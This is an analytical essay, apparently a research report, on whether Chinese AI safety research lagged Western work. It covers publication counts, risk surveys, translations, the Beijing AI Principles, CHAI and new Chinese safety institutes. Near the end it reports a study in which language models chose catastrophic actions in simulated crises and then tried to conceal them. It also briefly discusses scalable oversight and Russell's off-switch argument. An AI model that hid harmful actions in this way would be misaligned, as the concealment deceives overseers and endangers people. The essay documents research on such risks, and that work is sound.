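ETO's definition of AI safety research is a poor fit for the claim about AGI. It covers work that is mainly about making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness, explainability, biased data, user training, and robots that work alongside people. It also includes alignment and the control of AI systems, so it does not exclude AGI safety, but these topics are a small part of it. The prominent research clusters ETO identified for 2017 to 2022 concerned data poisoning, algorithmic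 fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

The exclusions are more surprising. ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas and theoretical arguments about ethics, and it is less likely to count public policy research or articles that mainly define questions for the future. *Concrete Problems* is largely a research agenda, so it would probably not count. Zhao's essay on living with a superintelligence would fail as a theoretical and political argument. Gao and Huang's paper might get in on the strength of its proposals for monitoring an AGI, or might fail as policy advice. Liao and colleagues' defence against altered images, on the other hand, belongs to a topic that ETO lists by name. (Toner and Acharya's study would not count either, because ETO excludes studies of AI research.)

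These rules are sensible given ETO's aim, which was to measure work that makes deployed systems safer. ETO acknowledges that people with longer-term concerns may have a different body of research in mind. But most writing on AGI safety before 2022 was about systems that did not exist yet, and much of it consisted of arguments and research agendas.

ETO's shares reveal little about AGI, because China's rounded share could be the same with or without any Chinese research on AGI safety. Twelve percent of 30,000 articles is 3,600 Chinese articles. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of them were about controlling AGI. Without those 100, China's share would have been 11.7 percent, which still rounds to 12.

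### Alignment research

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) made a narrower count, covering only alignment research, in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They started from an existing bibliography of the field, added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own finds, and removed anything that was not about alignment. This left 707 preprints. They also collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers publish their ideas. The combined number of preprints and posts rose from fewer than 20 a year to more than 400 a year in about five years.

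The 707 preprints equal about 2 percent of ETO's 30,000 safety articles, though the periods differ slightly. The true figure is uncertain because the collection had gaps. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the number of preprints dropped sharply after 2019, suspected that they had missed recent work, and trained a classifier to find more. The classifier would score an alignment paper higher than another AI paper about 75 percent of the time. With their chosen cut-off score, it added 4,621 preprints, more than six times the original number. A stricter cut-off would have added fewer, so the estimated size of the field depends a good deal on that choice.

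Kirchner and colleagues do not break their figures down by country, but they list the five most prolific authors in each of five subfields. Some people appear more than once, so the lists contain 21 different names. One is a pseudonym, and the others worked at Western institutions or independently. Several were at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, whose proposal on human values Zhai and Peng had dismissed in 2016.

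This supports the claim that the West was ahead in AGI safety, but the way Kirchner and colleagues built their collection weakens the evidence. Their bibliographies, newsletter and forum were all in English and came from a community based largely in the United States and Britain. The collection could easily have missed a researcher in Beijing who wrote about controlling AGI but never took part in that community. The list also includes only the most prolific authors, so it doesn't rule out Chinese authors who published less.

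Kirchner and colleagues found three times as many forum posts as preprints, and the posts were more often about theory. ETO's publication counts would miss nearly all of these posts, so they could understate the Western lead in AGI safety even if they measure the lead in broad safety well. Chinese scientists also argued about strong AI outside research journals, as Huang and Zhou did in a magazine, but nothing on the scale of the forum has turned up in China for these years.

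### Frontier safety papers after ChatGPT

Concordia AI has counted Chinese papers using a definition closer to AGI safety. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, draws on a database of papers and preprints with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. The papers had to study the safety of "frontier" AI, which mostly meant large general-purpose models but also included some models for scientific research. Concordia left out safety work on smaller models, so most of the older research on image classifiers would not qualify.

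It found an average of 6 papers a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next six, or about 130 in all. ETO's totals, again assuming constant growth, imply between 130 and 180 Chinese safety articles a month in 2023 and 2024. So even when Chinese interest was rising quickly, there were only about a tenth as many papers on frontier safety as on safety in the broad sense.

Some of the papers address concerns close to those of Bostrom and Amodei. Researchers at Tianjin University built a test for language models that includes questions about power-seeking and self-awareness. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worked on using weaker models to correct stronger ones, a form of scalable oversight, which Gao and Huang had left out in 2021. Alignment was the most common topic, but the database also includes work on watermarking AI-generated text and detecting deepfakes, which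 has much less to do with losing control of a machine.

Concordia also measured how concentrated the work was. It looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually direct the research, and listed every group with a member in that position on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. A list from October 2023 had 13, but Concordia had since raised its standard for inclusion. One of the 11 groups is at Microsoft's research laboratory in China, and another is at ByteDance, whose relevant researchers worked in the United States. Concordia's definition of a Chinese paper is therefore looser than one based on the country where the authors work.

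The report gives no matching Western figure, so it cannot show whether China was behind. Its trend also cannot be extended back to 2021. The low starting point of 6 papers a month suggests that there were even fewer before 2023, which agrees with Ng's statement that Chinese technical work had advanced a great deal in a year. In July 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report, and the figures from 2024 are best read as a record of the first burst of activity after ChatGPT. Hardly any Chinese group had a frontier model to study in 2021, so a count by Concordia's rules would have been near zero that year whether or not Chinese researchers cared about AGI.

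## Surveys of researchers' beliefs about risk

A survey can show whether Chinese researchers saw no danger in AGI or saw one and worked on other things, which publication counts cannot. Zeng Yi, the AI scientist who later addressed the Security Council, and Kang Sun put the question to people in China for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. They ran the survey from 18 May to 14 July 2021, the same weeks in which Gao and Huang's paper appeared online. They published the results in March 2023, but ChatGPT cannot have influenced the answers, because it came out more than a year after the survey closed.

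### The 2021 survey in China

Zeng and Sun received 1,049 questionnaires and discarded 17 as invalid. Of the remaining 1,032 respondents, about 300 worked in AI, with 14 percent of the sample being AI scholars and 15 percent developing AI technology. Another 27 percent worked in other natural sciences, 5 percent in the humanities and social sciences, and 38 percent in other occupations. Sixty-three respondents held honours from BAAI or from one of three Chinese societies for AI, computing and automation.

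The questionnaire used "strong AI" to cover both AGI and superintelligence, and its definition did not require consciousness. Some respondents still said strong AI was impossible because machines cannot have consciousness or emotions.

| View | All respondents | Respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68% | 72% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
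| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69% | 69% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | 69% | 76% |

The higher figure for existential risk among respondents with honours means little, because it comes from about 61 answers and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. People outside AI were more likely than people in AI to say that strong AI poses an existential risk, so the figure for AI scholars and developers must be somewhat below 68 percent.

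More than 76 percent of the AI scholars and developers thought strong AI was achievable. Most respondents did not expect it before 2050, which was the most popular date, followed by "after 2120". Fewer than 5 percent of respondents with honours expected autonomous AI to reach human level by 2030, while 21 percent thought it would at most match a fruit fly.

If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent of respondents thought both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that people should develop it (68 + 77 − 100). By the same arithmetic, more than a third thought that it poses such a risk and can coexist harmoniously with humans. Respondents who held these seemingly conflicting views presumably meant that a disaster could happen, not that they expected one.

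In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, Chinese students at elite institutions were also more likely to oppose than support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems (43 percent to 35 percent). The survey was conducted after the 2023 open letter. Students who opposed a pause may still have wanted research on safety.

### Weaknesses of the design

Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses an existential risk, but not how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a person says yes whenever the probability p that she gives to catastrophe is above some private threshold τ. The share of people who say yes is then

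share(yes) = P(p > τ).

If most people have a threshold of 1 percent, Zeng and Sun's result means that about two-thirds of respondents put the chance of catastrophe above 1 percent. If the threshold is 50 percent, it means that about two-thirds thought catastrophe more likely than not. The survey results do not show which threshold respondents used.

Zeng and Sun also did not ask respondents whether safety research deserved more priority than it had. They themselves recommend starting this research early, because solutions may not be ready before strong AI arrives, but nobody knows how many respondents would have agreed.

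When asked an open question about the risks of strong AI, respondents most often said that people might be unable to control it. Others mentioned unemployment, inequality and rule by machines. These answers are the best evidence of what respondents had in mind. The question's wording implied that there were risks but did not suggest loss of control, so many people in China evidently knew of Bostrom's central worry or had thought of something like it.

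Recruitment is a more serious problem. The researchers posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it on WeChat, through friend groups and Moments, the app's news feed. BAAI and the three societies invited the 63 experts. Anyone who found strong AI silly or boring could ignore the link, and friends of AI ethics researchers probably care more than most people about its risks.

Self-selection of this kind may have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, with slightly different wording, gave a median of 5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, which may explain part of the gap, but the two groups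 also differed in other ways.

Huang Tiejun joined the first discussions about the Chinese survey and helped Zeng and Sun reach the organisations, so the survey is not wholly independent of the 2021 paper he co-wrote. But there is no sign that he affected the answers, and the finding that most respondents saw an existential risk does little to support his claim of neglect.

### Western surveys of machine-learning researchers

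Western researchers chose their samples more carefully. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in May and June 2016, and 352 replied. They left the subject out of the invitation so that it would not attract people with strong views. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that its long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

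Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran a second survey in late 2019, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They contacted 3,030 people, mainly researchers who had published at the same conferences three years after the first group, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Its definition of AI safety was broad, with interpretability, robustness and alignment as examples. Sixty-eight percent of respondents wanted AI safety to have more priority, compared with just under half in 2016, but the definition had changed between the surveys, which may explain some of the increase.

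*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the forecasts from the 2019 survey. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2 percent.

AI Impacts, a research project that helped run the 2016 survey, surveyed researchers again in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives three versions of its question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, and the second limited the period to the next 100 years. The third, which is closest to AGI safety, asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause it. Each participant got only one version. In 2023 the mean answer to the first version was 16.2 percent, far above the median of 5 percent, so a minority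 must have given very high probabilities.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 machine-learning authors | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 373 machine-learning authors | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median 2% |
| Zeng and Sun | 2021 | 1,032 people in China, 29% of them in AI | Does strong AI pose an existential risk? | 68% yes |
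| AI Impacts | 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers surveyed | Chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5% |

The Chinese respondents seem much more alarmed than those in the other surveys, but they may hold the same opinion. Someone who thinks a bridge has a 5 percent chance of collapsing will also call it dangerous.

The 2016 and 2019 surveys classify respondents by where they took their first degree, so their regional results are a poor guide to what academics in China thought. In 2019, 39 percent of respondents had first degrees from Asia, but only 12 percent worked there. So few did research in China that Zhang and colleagues left them out of one comparison. Many respondents with Chinese degrees therefore worked at Western institutions.

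### Conflicting forecasts

In the 2016 survey, respondents with first degrees from Asia gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. The gap between China and the United States was even wider, at 28 years against 76. Zeng and Sun, however, write that their respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than people abroad did.

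Most of this conflict comes from how Zeng and Sun made their comparison. They used figures from Walsh (2017), *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, which surveyed 200 AI experts and 101 robotics experts, rather than those of Grace and colleagues. According to Zeng and Sun, Walsh found that 90 percent of AI scholars expected strong AI by around 2109, and 90 percent of robotics scholars leaned towards 2118.

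That is a misreading. Walsh asked each expert when the chance of human-level AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The years 2109 and 2118 are the median dates for a 90 percent chance, so they say how long it took a typical expert to become nearly certain. They are not dates by which 90 percent of experts expected anything. (They are also rough, since the last year that Walsh offered as an answer was 2100.)

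Zeng and Sun compare these dates with the 89 percent of their own respondents who expected strong AI to arrive at some point, including those who chose "after 2120". That figure would be the same if all 89 percent had chosen 2030, so it cannot show that Chinese respondents expected strong AI late.

A better comparison uses Walsh's dates for a 50 percent chance. The median was 2061 for AI experts and 2039 for non-experts, who were readers of a news website. Zeng and Sun's most popular date, 2050, falls between the two, which is unsurprising because 71 percent of their sample worked outside AI. This comparison is rough because the most popular answer is not a median, but it gives no sign that Chinese respondents expected a later date.

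The definitions also differ. Walsh asked about machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, while Zeng and Sun's strong AI had to be able to do everything humans can. The same person would give a later date for Zeng and Sun's definition.

Grace and colleagues' finding is not very secure either. Respondents with Asian degrees again gave earlier dates in 2019, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made, and they ask anyone who cites it to say so. They describe these respondents' forecasts as 49 percent shorter, but their coefficient of −0.47 on the logarithm of the number of years implies forecasts about 38 percent shorter (e^(−0.47) ≈ 0.62).

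The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as where respondents studied. In the 2019 survey, some people gave dates for fixed probabilities and others gave probabilities for fixed dates. The first group's timelines were shorter, by a slightly larger factor than the one separating respondents with Asian degrees from those with North American degrees. In 2016, respondents gave a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but those asked a logically similar question about automating every occupation gave the same chance within 122 years. A difference of a decade or two between forecasts from a Chinese and a Western questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of a difference in opinion.

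### Believing in the risk and working on it

Most of Zeng and Sun's respondents accepted that strong AI poses an existential risk, but the publication record suggests that very few Chinese researchers worked on it. These findings may be consistent, since people who believe something is dangerous seldom choose to study it professionally, and most of the respondents did not work in AI. Still, hardly any of the researchers who could have switched to the problem seem to have done so.

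The 2016 survey found the same gap among mostly Western researchers between accepting an argument for the risk and giving priority to work on it. Grace and colleagues showed respondents part of an argument by Stuart Russell for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy percent said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But only 8 percent thought working on the problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in the field, and 63 percent thought it was less valuable.

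The gap between researchers' belief in AGI risk and their work on it also existed in the West. It was wider in China, and that difference needs explaining.

In the 2016 survey, researchers with Chinese degrees expected high-level machine intelligence decades earlier than those with American degrees, yet the United States published far more safety research. This suggests that a belief in distant timelines does not explain why China published less, although several senior Chinese scientists called AGI remote.

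The comparison between countries is loose because many people with Chinese degrees worked in the West, but the evidence on individuals does not support the explanation either. In the 2019 survey, people more familiar with AI safety expected human-level AI slightly later, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

The belief that AGI was far off may still have reduced interest everywhere. The 2016 question was about the value of working on Russell's problem *now*, and some of the 63 percent may have thought it could wait. This would help explain why the field was small worldwide, but not why it was smaller in China.

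The other explanation is that Chinese researchers had no research programme to join. A student who worries about superintelligence needs a supervisor, a problem she can solve in a few years and a place to publish the result. Without these, she will probably still worry but work on something else.

In the 2019 survey, respondents with Chinese first degrees rated their familiarity with AI safety at 1.98 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, while those with American first degrees rated theirs at 2.48. Yet the Chinese group rated the importance of making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" at 2.53 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.19 for the American group. The Chinese group thus seems to have cared about the aim at least as much while knowing less about the research.

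Each group was small, with 23 to 56 people. The difference in familiarity is slightly more than twice its standard error and the difference in importance slightly less than twice, so either could be partly due to chance. Many of the people with Chinese degrees had also left China, so a shortage of supervisors there could affect them only through their earlier training and contacts. Europeans rated their familiarity at 2.12, closer to the Chinese group than to the American one, so the lack of a programme may have been a problem in much of Europe too.

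The respondents with Chinese degrees knew less about safety research, and a lack of opportunities to learn about it explains this somewhat better than indifference does. They rated alignment no lower, whereas *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, which could mean that a lack of concern kept them from learning about it.

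The rapid growth of Chinese work on frontier safety after 2022 is harder to interpret. It could have happened because large language models gave researchers something to experiment on, or because ChatGPT made AGI look closer. The growth is therefore consistent with both explanations for why there was less work before, a missing research programme and a belief that AGI was distant.

A research programme is not enough to close the gap between taking the danger seriously and working on it. *Concrete Problems* gave Western researchers a programme, but only 15 percent of the 2019 respondents called themselves very familiar with AI safety, broadly defined. The questionnaire gave having worked on the topic as an example of that rating, so the share who had worked on AGI safety in particular must have been much smaller. The lack of a programme therefore explains why China did less than the United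 States better than it explains why so few researchers anywhere worked on a danger that most of them took seriously.

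## Translations, lectures and institutions

By 2021, the best-known Western books about superintelligence were available in Chinese. CITIC Press, a Beijing trade publisher, brought out Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, less than a year after the English original. Zhejiang Education Publishing House followed with Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in 2018. A Taiwanese bookshop also lists an edition of Bostrom's book in traditional characters, with a subtitle advertising the best answer to the risks of AI, which Bostrom did not claim to have.

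Academics may not have needed the translations. Zhai and Peng discussed Stuart Russell's ideas about human values in 2016, at least four years before his book on them came out in Chinese. Gao, Huang and their colleagues cited *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* in English, although Chinese editions of both existed. A translation is some evidence of public interest, since a publisher expected it to sell, but it is weaker evidence that any researcher took up the subject because of the book.

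Western safety writing also reached Chinese policy bodies. DigiChina translated parts of an "AI Security White Paper" by a leading Chinese think tank, which traces concern about AI from Asimov's laws of robotics to the Asilomar Principles of 2017. One of those principles is that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI. But the white paper mentions Asilomar only to show that people have long worried about AI, and then discusses the security risks of immature technology.

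### The Beijing AI Principles

On 25 May 2019 several leading Chinese institutions endorsed research on the risks of AGI by issuing the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), with Zeng Yi as lead drafter. The last clause, "Long-term Planning", calls for continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) lists the institutions as BAAI, Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league that included Baidu.

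TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) credited the drafters for acknowledging these risks and found their text more substantive than the principles just issued by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But it also noted the lack of concrete steps. Under the clause on AGI, research "should be encouraged", but there is no mention of who should encourage it or pay for it.

Three weeks later, a national expert committee issued its own principles. In DigiChina's translation, the corresponding passage calls for research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" but does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The national wording is vaguer, even though Zeng and Huang Tiejun both sat on the committee.

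Zeng did not think the principles would be put into practice without further effort. China Daily reported in June 2019 that he said many AI scientists and engineers had no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of their work, and that he wanted more education for them. Gao and Huang made a similar point two years later, though Zeng was discussing a wider range of effects and did not single out Chinese scientists.

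Seven researchers, all at Peking University, wrote the 2021 paper. They said that Chinese academics rarely attended to AGI safety, although their university had publicly supported such research two years earlier as one of the institutions behind the Beijing principles. Both statements can be true if the principles' clause on AGI research had little effect, and there is no sign that it led to a research group or a grant programme on AGI. Part of the principles' audience was also foreign. The drafters published them in English, and a German data-protection journal reprinted them in October 2019 under the name of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

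### Russell's book and its endorsers

Russell's *Human Compatible* appeared in English in October 2019. CITIC Press published the Chinese translation, which *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) dates to between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a post on an effective altruism forum, credits a growing group of people who worked on China and global problems with supporting this translation and that of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and its donors paid for much of the Western research on AGI safety.

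In her February 2022 talk, Ng said that Huang, then BAAI's president, and Zhang Hongjiang, its chairman, had endorsed the Chinese edition in 2021. Zhang also publicly discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at one of China's most prestigious AI conferences. Such conversations were unusual, and Concordia later judged that, before 2023, frontier AI risks were not yet a common enough topic to get a dedicated discussion at either of the country's top two AI conferences.

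The book offers more of a research programme than *Superintelligence* does. Russell thinks engineers go wrong when they give a machine a fixed objective and assume it is the right one. He proposes building machines whose only aim is to help people get the future they prefer. These machines would be uncertain what that future is and would treat human behaviour as evidence about it.

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which the person knows and the machine does not. Switching off is worth 0. The machine expects E[U] if it simply acts. If it proposes the action and lets her stop it, and she does so whenever U is negative, it can expect

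E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average, while leaving the decision to her is worth 6. The advantage of leaving it to her shrinks if she often makes mistakes, and it vanishes if the machine becomes certain of U. Either problem could arise with a superintelligence, which might come to know people's preferences very well or regard their judgement as poor, but a doctoral student can work on both.

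The 2021 paper, which Huang co-wrote in the year he endorsed *Human Compatible*, contains none of this and does not cite Russell. Perhaps he and his co-authors had finished it before he read the book. But recommending a book on its cover takes very little effort and may have no effect on the recommender's own research.

Russell also spoke at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in June 2020, though his subject was autonomous weapons. He joined the academic committee of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance as well. These connections gave him access to senior people, but they did not lead students to work on the problems he studied.

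### Lectures and a newsletter

Concordia, the organisation Ng worked for, tried to reach researchers more directly. *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, describes the organisation as based in Beijing. In 2022 Ng wrote that Concordia had just finished China's first lecture series on alignment, and had translated some alignment works into Chinese to advertise the lectures.

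The speakers would have been a strong group in any country, and listeners in Beijing could hear about open problems from people who had helped to define them. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Tegmark had written *Life 3.0*, and Brian Christian had written *The Alignment Problem*, a popular history of the field. The other two speakers were David Krueger, an academic, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

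Shah also started the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2018, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, to summarise new research every week. Xiaohu Zhu kept a Chinese edition up to date with the English one, and the translations later appeared on the newsletter's website. The Chinese edition was probably more useful to researchers than the books, because it covered the years of technical work since *Life 3.0*.

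Chinese newcomers lacked a course like AGI Safety Fundamentals, a structured programme of reading and discussion through which many people in the West entered the field. When a member of the effective altruism forum asked about a Mandarin equivalent in 2022, respondents suggested books, the newsletter and Concordia's lectures, but no course.

Chinese material was scarce partly because those who supplied it chose to be cautious, not only because demand was lacking. The post on outreach in China advised against broad, "low-fidelity" publicity, which spreads a crude version of the ideas, and favoured careful translations and small programmes. That approach is sensible if a bad first impression is hard to undo.

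Chinese researchers had other places to discuss AGI, but safety was not the main subject. The China General Artificial Intelligence Annual Conference, which was due to hold its seventh meeting in Lanzhou in 2022, brought together computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and others interested in AGI. The conference seems to have dealt mostly with how to build AGI. Microsoft Research's Asian laboratory began a lecture series on responsible AI in November 2022, according to the company's *Societal AI*. The first speaker, a neuroscientist, discussed when people are accountable for their behaviour.

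### Audience and results

The evidence that these materials existed is much stronger than the evidence that they changed what anyone worked on. There are no sales figures for the translated books, attendance figures for Concordia's lectures or subscriber counts for the Chinese newsletter. The English newsletter had about 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, so its Chinese readership was probably very small.

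*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023) gives the most pessimistic account. Lao Mein, the pseudonym of a Chinese writer on an English-language forum, looked through Chinese AI safety forums in April 2023 and found that most posts were in English and most members were expatriates or lived outside China. People had been trying to build the field for more than five years, Lao Mein wrote, "and I see no field". The only significant organisation, Concordia, did no technical research. Only one group did technical alignment work, and its founder was funding it himself because he could not navigate the Western charitable funding system.

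Lao Mein gave almost no links or figures, and one reply complained about this. Another reply came from someone whose interview about AI safety in a Chinese magazine had been viewed more than 100,000 times on WeChat, with only positive comments. Both this person and Lao Mein could be right, because 100,000 people may read about a danger without any of them changing jobs. Lao Mein agreed that the idea was not strange to Chinese people, but thought they would discuss it, think about it briefly and mostly forget it.

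Lao Mein's co-workers usually said that AGI safety sounded interesting and that they might switch to it if a company paid well. This anecdote comes from one workplace, but it fits the gap between accepting the risk and working on it. If it is typical, a few well-paid jobs would have done more for the field than another translated book.

Lao Mein also blamed the connection with effective altruism, arguing that many Chinese people find it naive to work for nothing or to want to change the world. Others in the discussion knew many young Chinese people with such ideals. The connection still mattered in practice. A supervisor in Beijing can give a student a paper on reward hacking without mentioning any movement, but until about 2022 most of the people distributing such papers in China belonged to one.

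The 2021 paper is still the clearest case of uptake in the period, but it cites Bostrom in English and gives advice to policymakers.

### The same few people

A list of these events makes support for AGI safety look broader than it was, because several of the same people were behind them.

| Person | 2019 | 2020–2022 | After 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | Sat on the national AI governance committee | Co-wrote the 2021 paper, endorsed *Human Compatible* and helped Zeng and Sun recruit respondents | Signed the open letter calling for a pause |
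| Zeng Yi | Led the drafting of the Beijing principles and sat on the national committee | Ran the survey on strong AI | Spoke to the UN Security Council and founded safety institutes |
| Xue Lan | Sat on the national committee | Chaired it when it called for human control of AI | Presented China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |
| Zhou Bowen | Sat on the national committee for the company JD.com | | Heads Shanghai AI Laboratory |

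The first column comes from DigiChina's list of committee members. Membership alone is weak evidence of interest in AGI, because governments tend to appoint the same senior scientists to many committees. Huang's record is stronger evidence. He wrote about superintelligence, endorsed Russell's book and helped with Zeng's survey at around the same time, and he had no obligation to do any of them. Zhang, the other endorser, chaired the institute that Huang ran. Without these two men's involvement in 2020, there would be much less public evidence of Chinese support for AGI safety.

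The same few names recurred just as often on the Western side. Russell wrote the book, directed a research centre and appeared with Zhang. Shah earned his doctorate at that centre, founded the newsletter and lectured for Concordia. A small circle is normal for a young field, so the repeated names alone are not evidence that China was behind. However, the Western circle had students and research staff, while the Chinese one consisted largely of senior people with other jobs.

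### The size of the field

Russell's centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, is the best documented Western institution of this period. It opened in 2016 to study how people can keep control of machines that make decisions as well as or better than humans. In April 2022 it had 9 faculty investigators, about 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and 5 staff, along with 18 affiliated academics. Gifts from organisations and individuals provided most of its funding. Russell reports 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021, and six completed doctorates. The graduates went to places such as DeepMind, MIT and Stanford, where some of them could train or hire others.

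For comparison, Concordia found that China as a whole produced about six papers a month on frontier safety in 2023, after interest had begun to rise. The definitions differ, and some of CHAI's papers were on general topics, such as how to order the tasks a learning system practises on. Even so, one American centre in 2021 was producing papers at perhaps half the rate that China reached two years later.

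AI safety was a small field, and CHAI made up a large part of it. OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams, and Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Bostrom's institute at Oxford and MIRI in California were older but not large. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, estimated in 2022 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, and that about 50 million dollars had gone into such work in 2020. Russell called the field "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community", and his group sent its papers to mainstream conferences to avoid being confined to that community.

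Only a few hundred people worked on what Bostrom considers the most important problem humanity faces. The large majority of Western computer scientists gave AGI safety no more professional attention than their Chinese colleagues did. The West had several dozen research groups and teams in the field while China had almost none, and this lead depended on a handful of donors and founders who happened to care.

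No centre like CHAI is known to have existed in China between 2020 and 2022. The nearest counterparts were Zeng's centres, which worked on AI ethics and governance in general. The website that carries the Beijing principles also has *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, where "long-term" refers to the uncertain effects of AI on a growing child. BAAI had money and talented researchers but used them mainly to build AI. Tsinghua's governance institute studied policy, and Concordia did organising and translation work. Someone who heard Christiano lecture and wanted to spend five years on AGI safety would have had trouble finding a supervisor in China.

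Funding sources also mattered. Private donors funded CHAI before most of the profession took its subject seriously. Chinese scientists depended much more on state funds, whose priorities followed the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. The founder whom Lao Mein described could ask only foreigners for money.

### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Chinese scientists began to publish comprehensive surveys of alignment methods (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*), which can be connected with these early efforts. A group at Peking University posted one in October. Its many authors include Ng and Tse, who had helped organise the lectures, and Gao Wen, one of the scientists who had complained of neglect. Gao is listed last, as he was on the 2021 paper. Students also need a survey first, to learn which problems are open.

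That same month Concordia counted at least 13 notable Chinese laboratories that had recently published on AI safety, whereas Lao Mein had found a single group in April. Some of the difference must be growth, but most of it probably comes from their definitions. Concordia included work on robustness, interpretability and the common technique of tuning language models on human ratings, while Lao Mein counted only researchers whose purpose was alignment.

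By early 2025 the subjects were closer to those of *Concrete Problems*. Two papers, for example, were about scalable oversight. The first, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu and dealt with supervising AI systems that are better than people at a task. A person judges a critique of the system's answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. In the experiments, people found this easier and were often more accurate, but current AI models were poor at critiquing their own work in this way. In the second paper, researchers at Alibaba showed that a weak model supervises a stronger one better after a debate between two strong models.

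In another paper from that winter, researchers linked to Tsinghua ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 language models in settings such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose a catastrophic action without malicious prompting and then tried to conceal it. Models that reasoned better were often more deceptive. The experiment, which nobody could have run in 2021, was a crude test of behavior similar to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

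At the BAAI conference in June 2024, Tegmark's comments led several Chinese panellists to say they would like a national AI safety institute like those in Britain and the United States. Would-be national institutes then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai. Also in June 2024, Zeng announced a Chinese AI Safety Network, and he later led a municipal institute in Beijing that appears to test models.

In February 2025, Xue Lan presented a national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at a side event of the Paris AI summit. In Chinese it is called a research network, and "development" comes before "safety" in the name. The founding members were eight existing bodies: Peking University, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, BAAI, two Shanghai laboratories and two think tanks under the industry ministry. One of the think tanks works mainly on industrial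 development and does little work on AI, so Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to balance the members most focused on safety.

Singer and colleagues regard the association as a victory for a group of people who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. But its main function is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not seem designed to test models itself. Its leaders claimed government support, but its relationship with the government was ambiguous. Singer and colleagues think the Party backed it largely to gain a part in international discussions. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its best-known figures are Xue, Zeng, Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying. The association is good evidence that this circle's concerns had become respectable, but weaker evidence of how many people were doing the research.

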